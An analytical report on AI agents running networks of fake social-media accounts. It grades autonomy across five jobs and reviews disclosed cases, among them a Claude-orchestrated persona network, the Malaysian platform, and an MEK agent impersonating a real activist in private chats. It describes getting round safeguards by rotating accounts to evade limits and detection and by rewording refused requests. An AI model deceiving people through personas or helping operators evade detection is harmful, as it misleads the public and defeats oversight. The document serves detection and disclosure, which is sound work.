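# AI agents that run many online accounts with little human supervision

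## What running many accounts involves, and what counts as autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or an interface to a social media account. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes. That study, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". For running accounts, it also matters that the model chooses the actions, because programs that post on a timetable are much older than language models and need no judgement.

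An inauthentic account is one that misrepresents who runs it. A persona is the invented person who appears to run it, with a name, a history, opinions and a way of writing. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the operation and gives it its goal. An operation that aims to shape opinion covertly is an influence operation, though fraudsters run networks of personas too.

People usually run many accounts to make a view look widely shared. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, gives the example of someone who creates a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and uses them all to push the same political view for a week. Readers who see a dozen strangers express the view may think it is common. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in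 *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of agents could fabricate such consensus efficiently.

Running many accounts also extends an operator's reach. One election platform aimed at Malaysia had about a thousand accounts on X and let its users set how many artificial views each target should receive; Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. A fraudster can use each account to hold a private conversation with a different victim. Operators also need replacements when accounts are banned, and a ban does them more harm when new accounts cost more. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts on its own service, which it traced to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

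### The five jobs

Running many accounts involves five jobs, whatever the purpose: getting accounts, keeping personas consistent, choosing actions, writing messages, and adapting to results. People did all five at the Internet Research Agency, a firm in St Petersburg. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* drew on internal files that hackers leaked in 2014. According to the files, each worker was to run six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts, tweet 50 times a day, and comment on news articles 50 times a day. BuzzFeed could not prove the files were genuine, but nobody had shown any of the hackers' leaks to be false.

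One document suggested opening up to 100 accounts on the Huffington Post just to master its commenting system, which was manual work. A script can open accounts by repeating one registration routine with different names, but it fails when the site changes its form. An agent with a browser reads each page and works out what to enter.

A persona should stay consistent over time, so an account posing as a nurse in Ohio should not later pose as a farmer in Texas. Human workers keep notes, and the agency gave its staff archetypes to follow, with code names such as Gay Turtle and The Ghost of Marius the Giraffe. A script stores the name, home town and politics in a database and copies them into the profile, which keeps the profile consistent but doesn't help the account reply when a stranger asks the nurse how her shift went. A model can answer in character if it receives the persona's description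 and earlier posts along with the question. Anthropic found that influence operators increasingly save their instructions in files, some of which they reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

Choosing actions means deciding whether each account will like, repost, reply or stay silent. A human worker can do this by reading a thread and picking a comment to attack, and a script can do it by reposting everything a lead account publishes after a ten-minute delay. An AI model chose the actions in a commercial network of about 100 accounts that came to light in 2025.

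Of the five jobs, writing is the one in which a model's involvement is the weakest evidence of how the other four are done. A worker can type a comment, a script can paste a stock sentence, or a model can compose something new. For example, Anthropic shut down a one-person operation in rural Bangladesh whose custom program used Claude to produce fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts. Claude made up the stories, but an ordinary script set the format and quantity, and the operator had chosen which party the stories would favour.

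Finally, an operator adapts to the response. In one report, the Russian agency's staff wrote that American readers took pro-Russian comments extremely badly and assumed that the commenters were ideologues or paid. A script can adapt only in ways its author foresaw, for instance by repeating whichever of two slogans drew more likes. A model can read the hostile replies, infer what annoyed people and try another approach, though this may not persuade anyone.

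The table gives the test for each grade.

| Job | Person | Fixed script | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting accounts | Someone fills in the forms or buys the accounts | A program repeats one registration routine | A model reads each page and decides what to enter |
| Keeping personas consistent | A worker remembers or looks up who the persona is | A database supplies fixed details | A model uses a stored history to respond in character |
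| Choosing actions | Someone decides what each account does | A timetable or preset rule decides | A model decides after reading the situation |
| Writing messages | Someone writes them | A program copies text or fills in a template | A model composes them |
| Adapting to results | Someone studies the response and changes course | A program applies a rule that its author set beforehand | A model interprets the response and changes course |

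The grade identifies who or what makes the routine choice while the operation runs, not who built the software. If two share a job, the grade includes both. If the evidence does not show who or what makes the choice, the grade is "unknown", which is common for operations that outsiders can see only partly.

Most existing scales of automation assign one level to a whole system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back, through the levels for self-driving cars, to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a recent version for AI. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. (The "operator"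 on this scale directs every step, so the operator of an account network may well count as an "observer".) The paper also usefully separates autonomy from ability, since a weak agent left alone with a simple task has more autonomy than a capable one that must ask before each action. But a single level fits badly when a person buys the accounts, a script posts from them and a model writes the posts.

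The table leaves out goal-setting because people set the goals in the documented operations. The possible exception is so far hypothetical. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts influence systems into levels. The lowest is people using models to draft content, followed by coordinated personas under human direction, then agents that adjust messages and targets with less supervision. The highest is "goal-revising" swarms, which would change their own intermediate objectives. The paper calls this level speculative and reports no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It also warns against mistaking coordination for autonomy. A thousand accounts that repost central messages on a schedule are coordinated and automated, but nothing in the network makes decisions.

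### Meliorator, a network run by script

Meliorator, a software package that affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT used to run fictitious people on X, came close to that description. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), a joint advisory with the US Cyber National Mission Force and Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes how it worked. The US Justice Department announced the search of 968 X accounts on the day the advisory was released in July 2024, though the software may have created others.

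In a control panel tab called "souls", the user picked an archetype, and the program filled in any details left blank, including location, political views and biography, before registering the account. Another tab, called "thoughts", held preset scenarios in which a persona or group of personas would like, share, repost or comment. Some personas had full profiles and did most of the posting, while others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The software assembled a third type from data gathered online, and these personas built up followers and repeated disinformation from other accounts. The output was not subtle. One supposed resident of Minneapolis posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces.

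US officials called the system AI-enhanced, and AI did produce profile photos. The FBI said the tool could also frame a message to suit an archetype but did not explain how, and the Justice Department mentioned text generation only as something such packages may include. So the grade for getting accounts is "script". For personas and actions, a person made the selections and a script carried them out. The writing was at least partly scripted, and it is unknown whether a model contributed. The FBI describes no automatic adjustment to results, so people apparently made any adjustments. People also set the goal. A deputy editor-in-chief of RT organised the development, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later led a group that had access to the network.

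Meliorator could receive and answer direct messages but generally avoided them, because answering would have required responding in real time. Language models are good at real-time conversation, which is one reason to expect later networks to look different.

### How far operators let models run

The fullest recent account of how much operators delegate to AI is the cyber operations chapter of Anthropic's misuse report, which covers hacking rather than account networks. According to the report, some attackers only chatted with Claude, using it as an engineering assistant while they built malicious software. Others had it carry out parts of an attack, running commands on victims' networks and taking data, while a person chose each target. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents scouted, broke into and stole from several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input.

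The same chapter mentions a fleet of data collectors that ran on a preset schedule with no human in the loop. Supervision was very low, but the fleet might rate no higher than "script" for choosing actions in the table above. The absence of human involvement doesn't establish that a model makes the decisions, though press coverage of AI-run operations tends to treat the two as the same.

Anthropic cautions that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including those about choosing targets, making money from what they stole and reviewing results. It also cautions that autonomy and severity of harm are separate. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy and risk are also separate in ordinary use. When Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million agent actions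 from 1 to 10, routine system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, whereas moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

I would not assume without evidence that the range reported for hacking also applies to account networks, and the influence cases in the same report give some reason for caution.

In several of the operations, Claude worked as a writer or sub-editor in a newsroom-like process that people already ran. Anthropic also can no longer observe an operation once it goes live, so it has better evidence of who wrote the messages than of who decided what the accounts did with them.

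### Supervision, in accounts per person-hour

Supervision is how often a person must decide, approve or repair something while the operation runs. A rough measure is the number of accounts active in a day divided by the hours people spent working on them that day. The Internet Research Agency's quota was 16 accounts per worker, and Spyscape's *Inside Russia’s Notorious ‘Internet Research Agency’ Troll Farm* reports 12-hour shifts there by 2015. That is about 1.3 accounts per person-hour, or 45 minutes per account. At that rate, 968 accounts would require about 60 workers a day.

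Now suppose that an agent runs 1,000 accounts while one person spends two hours a day approving its plans. The figure rises to 500 accounts per person-hour, or about seven seconds of attention per account each day. If one account in ten gets stuck each day and each repair takes three minutes, repairs add five hours of work and the figure falls to about 143. The seven-hour total is still only about 1% of the 750 hours a day that 1,000 accounts would take at the Russian agency's rate. But the repairs more than triple the person's work, which is why the reliability of agents on ordinary websites matters.

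Robotics has a similar calculation, called fan-out, for the number of robots one person can handle at once. It adds the time a robot can safely go without attention to the time each intervention takes, then divides the total by the intervention time. An account that runs for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of help has a fan-out of 60 divided by 3, or 20. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one person could command eight to twelve robots, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study in which the benefit levelled off at about eight.

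Accounts per person-hour needs to be read alongside the five grades, because a timer that reposts slogans from 10,000 accounts would score very high on it. Counting approvals alone would also mislead. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, but interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The experienced users had switched from checking each step to watching for problems.

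### The Breakout Scale

None of this shows whether an operation worked. Investigators usually judge that with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) devised in *The Breakout Scale* because outsiders can rarely measure changes of opinion and often do not know what an operator wanted. They can observe whether a message left the community where the operator planted it.

In Category One, the message stays in one community on one platform. A Polish operation in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes but failed to catch on, and the tweeting fell back to zero within a couple of hours. In Category Two, either the message spreads to new communities on a single platform, or the operator posts it on several platforms and it spreads on none. Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, belongs in Category Two because the reactions to its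 posts came from its own members.

An operation is in Category Three when its material spreads among real communities on several platforms but has not reached the mainstream press. Few operations stay there long, because widely shared stories tend to attract reporters. An operation reaches Category Four when traditional media carry its material, as when Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations from a fake website that an Iranian operation had built. Category Five applies when a celebrity or politician amplifies the message. Category Six covers operations that trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. The Russian theft and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 qualifies because senior party officials resigned over it.

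An operation can move up or down the scale, and a high category does not prove success. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged one side to bring firearms, which puts the operation in Category Six. But fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

Investigators do not always apply the categories strictly. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it reported no evidence that the videos reached an audience beyond the accounts carrying them. By Nimmo's wording, that looks more like Category Two, unless some of those accounts belonged to people outside the operation. The number of accounts does not affect the rating. The Malaysian platform had a thousand accounts and was rated Category Two.

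The scale also assumes that an operator wants a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that seek to go viral but is limited for those that do not depend on wide exposure. An operation that uses a persona to win one person's trust over a month of private messages may stay in Category One, however much that person loses.

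## Influence networks run through commercial AI models, 2025 to 2026

A business that sold influence to clients used Claude to run a network of about 100 accounts. Anthropic disclosed the network in April 2025 in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). Claude wrote comments for accounts on X and Facebook, which models had done before, but it also read other people's posts and decided whether a given account should like, share, comment on or ignore them. Anthropic considered this the most novel misuse it had detected and called Claude the network's "orchestrator".

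### How the April 2025 network made a decision

Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. A language model retains nothing between requests unless the surrounding software resends the earlier material, so an operator with a hundred personas has to store them outside the model. This operator stored them as JSON, a text format with labelled fields. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, this structure kept each persona consistent across platforms and in its behaviour. Candid.Technology reports that the operation tracked and updated each persona's attributes, past engagement and favoured themes. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* adds that the records tracked changes in each persona's political stance.

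A single decision probably went in the following order, which is inferred from these descriptions. The software gave Claude a post by a real user, the persona's record, and the client's political aims. Claude then picked one of the four actions. If it chose to comment, it wrote the comment in the persona's voice and language, and sometimes also wrote a prompt for an image generator and evaluated the resulting picture. The account took the action, and the software added it to the record used for the next decision.

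Suppose a client wants support for a new port, and one persona is a retired teacher who likes the project but worries about the cost. A stranger posts a sarcastic joke about the budget. A script that searches for the word "port" can only respond in ways its programmer planned for posts containing that word. A model can recognise the joke, find in the record that the teacher argued with the same stranger two days ago, and ignore the post. "Ignore" may be the most interesting of the four options because it is hard to write a rule for when to stay silent.

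Still, Claude had only a few options to choose from. People had decided whom to work for and what each client wanted, and Anthropic described such users as running their networks "semi-autonomously". Anthropic did not explain in its summary how the operator selected the posts that Claude saw, or whether anyone approved Claude's choices before the accounts acted. Approval matters a great deal for supervision, because someone who reads every comment before it is posted still does much of the work of running the accounts by hand, even if they rarely change a word. Without knowing whether anyone did this, or how many people worked on the network, nobody can calculate its accounts per person-hour.

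The operator kept a separate set of narratives for each client. The clients were in several countries outside the United States, and Candid.Technology reports at least four campaigns. This arrangement suits a business because the same software can serve a new client once someone supplies new aims and personas. The narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm that any state was involved.

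The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. "Engaged with" describes what the fake accounts did, so it may include likes that the recipients never noticed. If the total was 30,000, each persona made contact with about 300 real users on average. The operator seems to have wanted this kind of reach, since it promoted moderate political views through long-running engagement rather than virality. By Nimmo's wording, the network probably belongs in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, but the scale was never well suited to operations of this sort.

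It is unclear whether the network adapted to results, because the published descriptions do not show Claude studying which comments had worked and changing its approach. According to Candid.Technology, the accounts had standing instructions for replying to people who accused them of being bots. Claude wrote those replies, following an approach the operator had set beforehand.

### Malaysia: a platform that Claude helped to build

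Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 contains nine influence cases. They came more than a year later, when models were far more capable, but the report describes no case in which a model decided whether to like or share each post.

The Malaysian election platform was the largest of these networks, with about a thousand X accounts. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to the platform while presenting it as a defence against disinformation. In its sales material, the company promised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". It also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

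Claude helped to build most of the platform. One part combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build another part, a set of dashboards for managing the accounts and counting their likes and views. Software for a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse collected articles from real Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them several times and published them under invented bylines. The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media with the attribution removed. Claude also worked on dossiers of false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. It refused some requests, and the operator then negotiated milder wording.

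It is much less clear who decided what the thousand accounts did. Anthropic says that the operator used Claude to "engineer and run" the network, which could mean that Claude chose the accounts' actions or only that it wrote and maintained a program that chose them. The known details suggest that a program chose them. A preset routine prepared each account before use, and a customer's setting determined how many artificial views a target received. A program could also add views to a post without judging what the post says.

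The dashboards recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. Even if the figures are accurate, they count artificial activity and provide little information about voters. The platform's more visible products were modest. The operator registered the Malaysia Pulse domain in May 2026, and a linked YouTube channel had published one video.

### Software that a model wrote and decisions that a model made

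Both the April 2025 network and the Malaysian platform could fairly be called "AI-driven", but the April accounts needed Claude for every choice of action, whereas the Malaysian accounts may have needed it only while someone was building or repairing the software.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar case, involving two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), members of one group wrote prompts in Chinese asking for social media posts that criticised American data centres, written as if by Americans of various backgrounds. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also had ChatGPT extract usernames and format data for worksheets,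 which suggests that somebody tracked the accounts in a spreadsheet. If the code worked, those logins would rate "script" in the five-job table, even though a model wrote the script.

The difference affects what a ban can achieve. When Anthropic banned the April operator, the network lost the model that chose its actions, at least until the operator connected another one. But a ban does not delete software that Claude has already written, so a posting script can keep running until the social media platform removes its accounts.

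How an operation uses a model also affects the evidence available to the model's developer. Every choice that Claude made for the April network passed through Anthropic's service. When Claude only writes a script, Anthropic can see it write the code but not what the code does afterwards. Developers therefore have their best evidence about operations in which their own models make the most decisions.

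### Bangladesh: a model inside a script

In the one-person Bangladeshi operation, a script named fake_news_3.py controlled the process and Claude generated the text. Each time, the script requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, equivalent to 100 of these batches. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and detection.

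After Claude wrote a batch, the material moved through fixed cloud-storage folders and became audio and video. A second script queued the videos on YouTube a month or more ahead. The operator said the material was also meant for continuous livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. The operator wanted the stories simple enough for "even village people" and wrote that nobody knew the news was fake.

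Anthropic describes the operation as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight once it was running, which is a fair description of its supervision. But videos were published on a schedule, which made it difficult to adapt, since a video queued in March for April cannot respond to what viewers said in between. Because the news was invented, the videos did not have to keep up with events. Anthropic reports no personas with histories or conversations to maintain, so the operation did not use a model for the work where it would have been most useful.

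Its reach is uncertain even by the standards of these cases, because Anthropic could not identify the channels that published the whole output.

### A shared agent, a real activist and a committee

Anthropic linked the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, to a network that gave a model much more autonomy than the Bangladeshi script did. At least four of the people involved worked for the official media of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the MEK's political front. They used a shared agent platform named Viktor, which ran on Claude and kept long-term memory files for each workspace.

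Such files work like the persona records of the April network, except that they mainly hold instructions. The software supplies them to the model in later sessions, so nobody has to repeat the instructions. Over time the users added banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One person loaded the MEK's founding doctrine for others to reuse. According to Anthropic, this let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session.

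The network's most unusual persona impersonated a real activist. The operators had the agent clone his Telegram account, told it in Persian that it was now him, and had it read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts through private messages, which Meliorator had generally avoided. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

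The network also collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological dossiers on dozens of individuals. The impersonating accounts sent one fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. These numbers are small for a propaganda campaign, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two. That rating is a poor measure of the danger to Iranians whose political views and arrest records are in the files.

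Yet people supervised this network closely. A committee approved work, and content passed from correctors to managers. The users often wrote "per our contract". Anthropic thought the network was probably centrally directed but could not confirm this, partly because the users did not share accounts or visibly coordinate.

Anthropic does not say whether the committee reviewed the replies in the live conversations. The committee could easily check an article or an avatar video before publication, but checking every chat message would slow the conversation down. So supervision may have been heavy for published material and light for private messages, in which case an average across the two would be misleading.

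People and software also shared the choice of actions. An automated pipeline coordinated posting schedules for networks of Instagram accounts, people approved content, and the agent decided what to say next in a conversation. Adaptation was similarly divided, with people revising the memory files and the agent responding to whatever a contact had just written.

### More accounts, narrower roles for the model

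In three other cases from the same report, Claude's documented work consisted mostly of writing.

| Operation | Accounts and sites | What Claude did | What people or scripts did | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts | Wrote and rewrote at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | A script fixed the format and published at scale; clients probably determined the politics | Category Two |
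| UAE-directed network against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Wrote intelligence briefs, reports for a front organisation, UN testimony and profiles of politicians and journalists | The operator funded the accounts and supplied a master doctrine file | Category Three |
| Kenyan political campaign | An unspecified number of accounts on one platform | Turned talking points into batches of exactly 50 posts | The operator chose the topics, arguments and hashtags | Category One |

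The French agency's network is an example of coordination without much autonomy. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. The network also rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. It had no consistent ideology, and Anthropic concluded that its politics changed with the client. A model makes it much easier to write so many versions, but a fixed program can request them all.

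The Kenyan operator used the same template for retail brands, and every fifth post in one promotion included a link. In this work, the model did little more than write copy.

In the UAE case, the operator gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, with standing orders to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. Deadshot was not the face of a social media account, and Anthropic does not describe Claude operating the 300 influencers. The rating in the table is also less certain than it appears. In its overview of trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its audience. If two speakers did deliver the text, the operation got further than its social media accounts suggest.

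A network can have many accounts without ever having operated. A surveillance platform that Anthropic linked to the vendor S2T had more than 255 synthetic accounts, apparently held for later use. Anthropic did not conclude that anyone had deployed them.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

The two operations with the best evidence of mainstream reach used models even less. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) covers "Dark Clark", a Russian operation aimed at Latin America, and "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that placed articles under false names.

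In Dark Clark, the operatives used ChatGPT mostly for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also focuses on the reports to superiors. In some cases, though, the operatives did create campaign material with ChatGPT. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they had it produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

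People did most of the other work, including writing that other operators get cheaply from a model. The operatives appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, supposedly devoted to India's ties with Latin America, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They used her name to hire, pay and direct researchers, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them containing original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

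The operation's best-documented success began with email and did not require a large network of accounts or an agent to run one. The operatives claimed that in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Lima from an address that purported to belong to the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. According to their internal reports, some schools complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

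Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT more directly, to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to draft pitches to editors from seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. That averages about one article per journalist per month, which a small office could have managed without AI, so ChatGPT's contribution was probably better English. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them.

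OpenAI rated the articles Category Four, though some were easier to place than that rating implies. NPR found that one persona had posted in the community section of Daily Kos. Bot Mutiny notes that staff do not review posts there before publication. Other outlets had large audiences, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These drew few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI rated them Category Two.

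So within one operation, invented journalists with about a hundred articles reached further than mass comments. The contrast with the French agency is even larger, since the 8,913 articles on its own sites rated only Category Two. Anthropic stopped that network early, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But OpenAI reports the same pattern. Among the 30 covert operations it exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic also saw the widest genuine reach where state media carried the material. One Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare content for a local FM station, and Anthropic rated that operation Category Four.

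OpenAI concluded that its two cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

### Who or what did each job

The table shows grades for the routine choices in the six main cases. "Probably" marks a grade inferred from how the operation worked, not taken from a direct statement.

| Case | Getting accounts | Keeping personas consistent | Choosing actions | Writing messages | Adapting to results |
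|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 network | Unknown | Script and model | Model | Model | Unknown |
| Malaysian platform | Unknown | Unknown | Probably script | Model for the news site and dossiers; unknown for the accounts | Unknown |
| Bangladeshi operation | Unknown | No personas reported | Script | Model | Unknown |
| MEK-aligned network | Unknown | Model | Person, script and model | Person and model | Probably person and model |
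| Dark Clark | Unknown | Probably person | Person | Mostly person, some model | Unknown |
| Bogus Bylines | Unknown | Unknown | Probably person | Probably person and model | Unknown |

The first column is unknown throughout because registration happens on social media platforms, where AI developers can't see it. But if an agent had used Claude or ChatGPT to fill in the registration forms, its requests would have passed through the developer's service. No developer reported this, which is weak evidence that these operators used other means, such as buying accounts or registering them by hand. The cloned Telegram account may be an exception, since Anthropic does not explain whether the agent opened it or only imitated its owner.

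Writing is the only job for which all six operations used a model. A claim that AI "ran" one of them therefore needs evidence from the other columns. Only the April 2025 network has an unqualified "model" entry for choosing actions.

### What a developer can and cannot see

An AI developer may find an influence operation while someone is still choosing targets and drafting material, whereas a social media company usually discovers it after posts are already circulating. But to track an operation once it is live, Anthropic has to rely on public reporting, data from other companies and searches for text that matches Claude's output, which often find little. In Anthropic's case on Russian state media, one matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and the company could not determine what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

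Early detection also makes it harder to judge how successful these operations could have been. Anthropic says that most of the influence content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. A low Breakout rating for one of those operations may mean that its messages were weak, or only that it had too little time to spread them. Bogus Bylines, by contrast, had at least 15 months to place its articles.

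Operators' own numbers are worse evidence. A firm selling a platform has a reason to show customers large figures, and an employee reporting to a superior has a similar one. Dark Clark's operatives took credit for events in which they had no part. They also claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman recounts that earlier reporting had attributed the story to Politology, a Russian influence organisation with roots in the Wagner Group. OpenAI could not establish whether the same organisation was behind both Dark Clark and the story. The operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, so OpenAI had plenty of evidence of their claims but had to look elsewhere to find out what they had achieved.

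Outsiders can check some of this. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. Fortune (2026) then contacted a listed author, who had not known that the site was using her name, and found that some listed experts had died before the institute existed. According to Brandt's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the site's experts included at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations staff members, none of whom had heard of it. The institute denied that it was illegitimate. Outsiders can confirm in this way that a public front is false, but not who or what wrote its articles or chose its actions, because only the developer holds the conversations with the model.

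Even the developer may misread those conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that a meaningful share of suspect activity consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translating text, changing code or building a website. An operator who asks only for such things may go unnoticed.

An operator can also split work between different companies' models. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI shared a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. Researchers at INPACT, which investigates Russian influence, found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. Each developer then sees part of the operation, and work that looks manual in one company's records may have been done with another company's model.

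The developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases, which also include a network of fake dating apps, are the most notable and novel it found and do not represent typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common autonomous networks are. If Anthropic favours novel cases, a network in which Claude ran every account by itself would have been an obvious choice. None of the nine influence cases describes one, which suggests that Anthropic had not found such a network or had not finished investigating it. This tells us little about operators who run open-weight models on their own machines, because no developer has their conversations to examine.

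## The 2026 campaigns in which agents reportedly opened their own accounts

The New York Times reported on 18 September 2026, citing unnamed US officials, that groups in Iran, China and Israel had run influence campaigns with agents built on Chinese open-weight models. Open-weight models, which the press usually calls open-source, are those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When operators run models on their own machines, evidence about them has to come from outside the AI companies.

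According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. Officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. In the campaigns run through Claude and ChatGPT, no developer had reported a model getting accounts.

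Other retellings of the Times article differ on how much the agents did. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) says they did "nearly the entire process" and describes the campaigns as relatively crude. Edelson (2026), in the Hebrew-language *מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד*, calls the campaigns fully autonomous and writes that they no longer need a human operator in the background. If the agents did only "nearly" everything, a person may still have bought the accounts or approved the posts. The retellings count as one piece of evidence, since they all rest on the same article. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers investigated the campaigns, so one of them may hold records showing how the accounts were created.

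### IntelEye bought its accounts

The campaign with the most public detail does not fit the claim that agents opened the accounts. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, operated about 1,000 accounts that joined discussion of Israel's coming elections. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and then handed control of them to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The two figures may explain why The Express Tribune refers to thousands of IntelEye accounts and The Jerusalem Post to roughly a thousand.

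IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, but only 1,000 worked, and it is unclear why the rest did not. If the seller supplied dead accounts, the failures had nothing to do with agents. If the platforms banned the accounts once agents began to use them, that would be good evidence that existing defences can catch agent-run accounts.

The agents ran on DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name. They published content for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and left comments on posts to boost engagement, which Sellek said did not work very well. He denied that this was an influence campaign and described it as defensive research, meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection.

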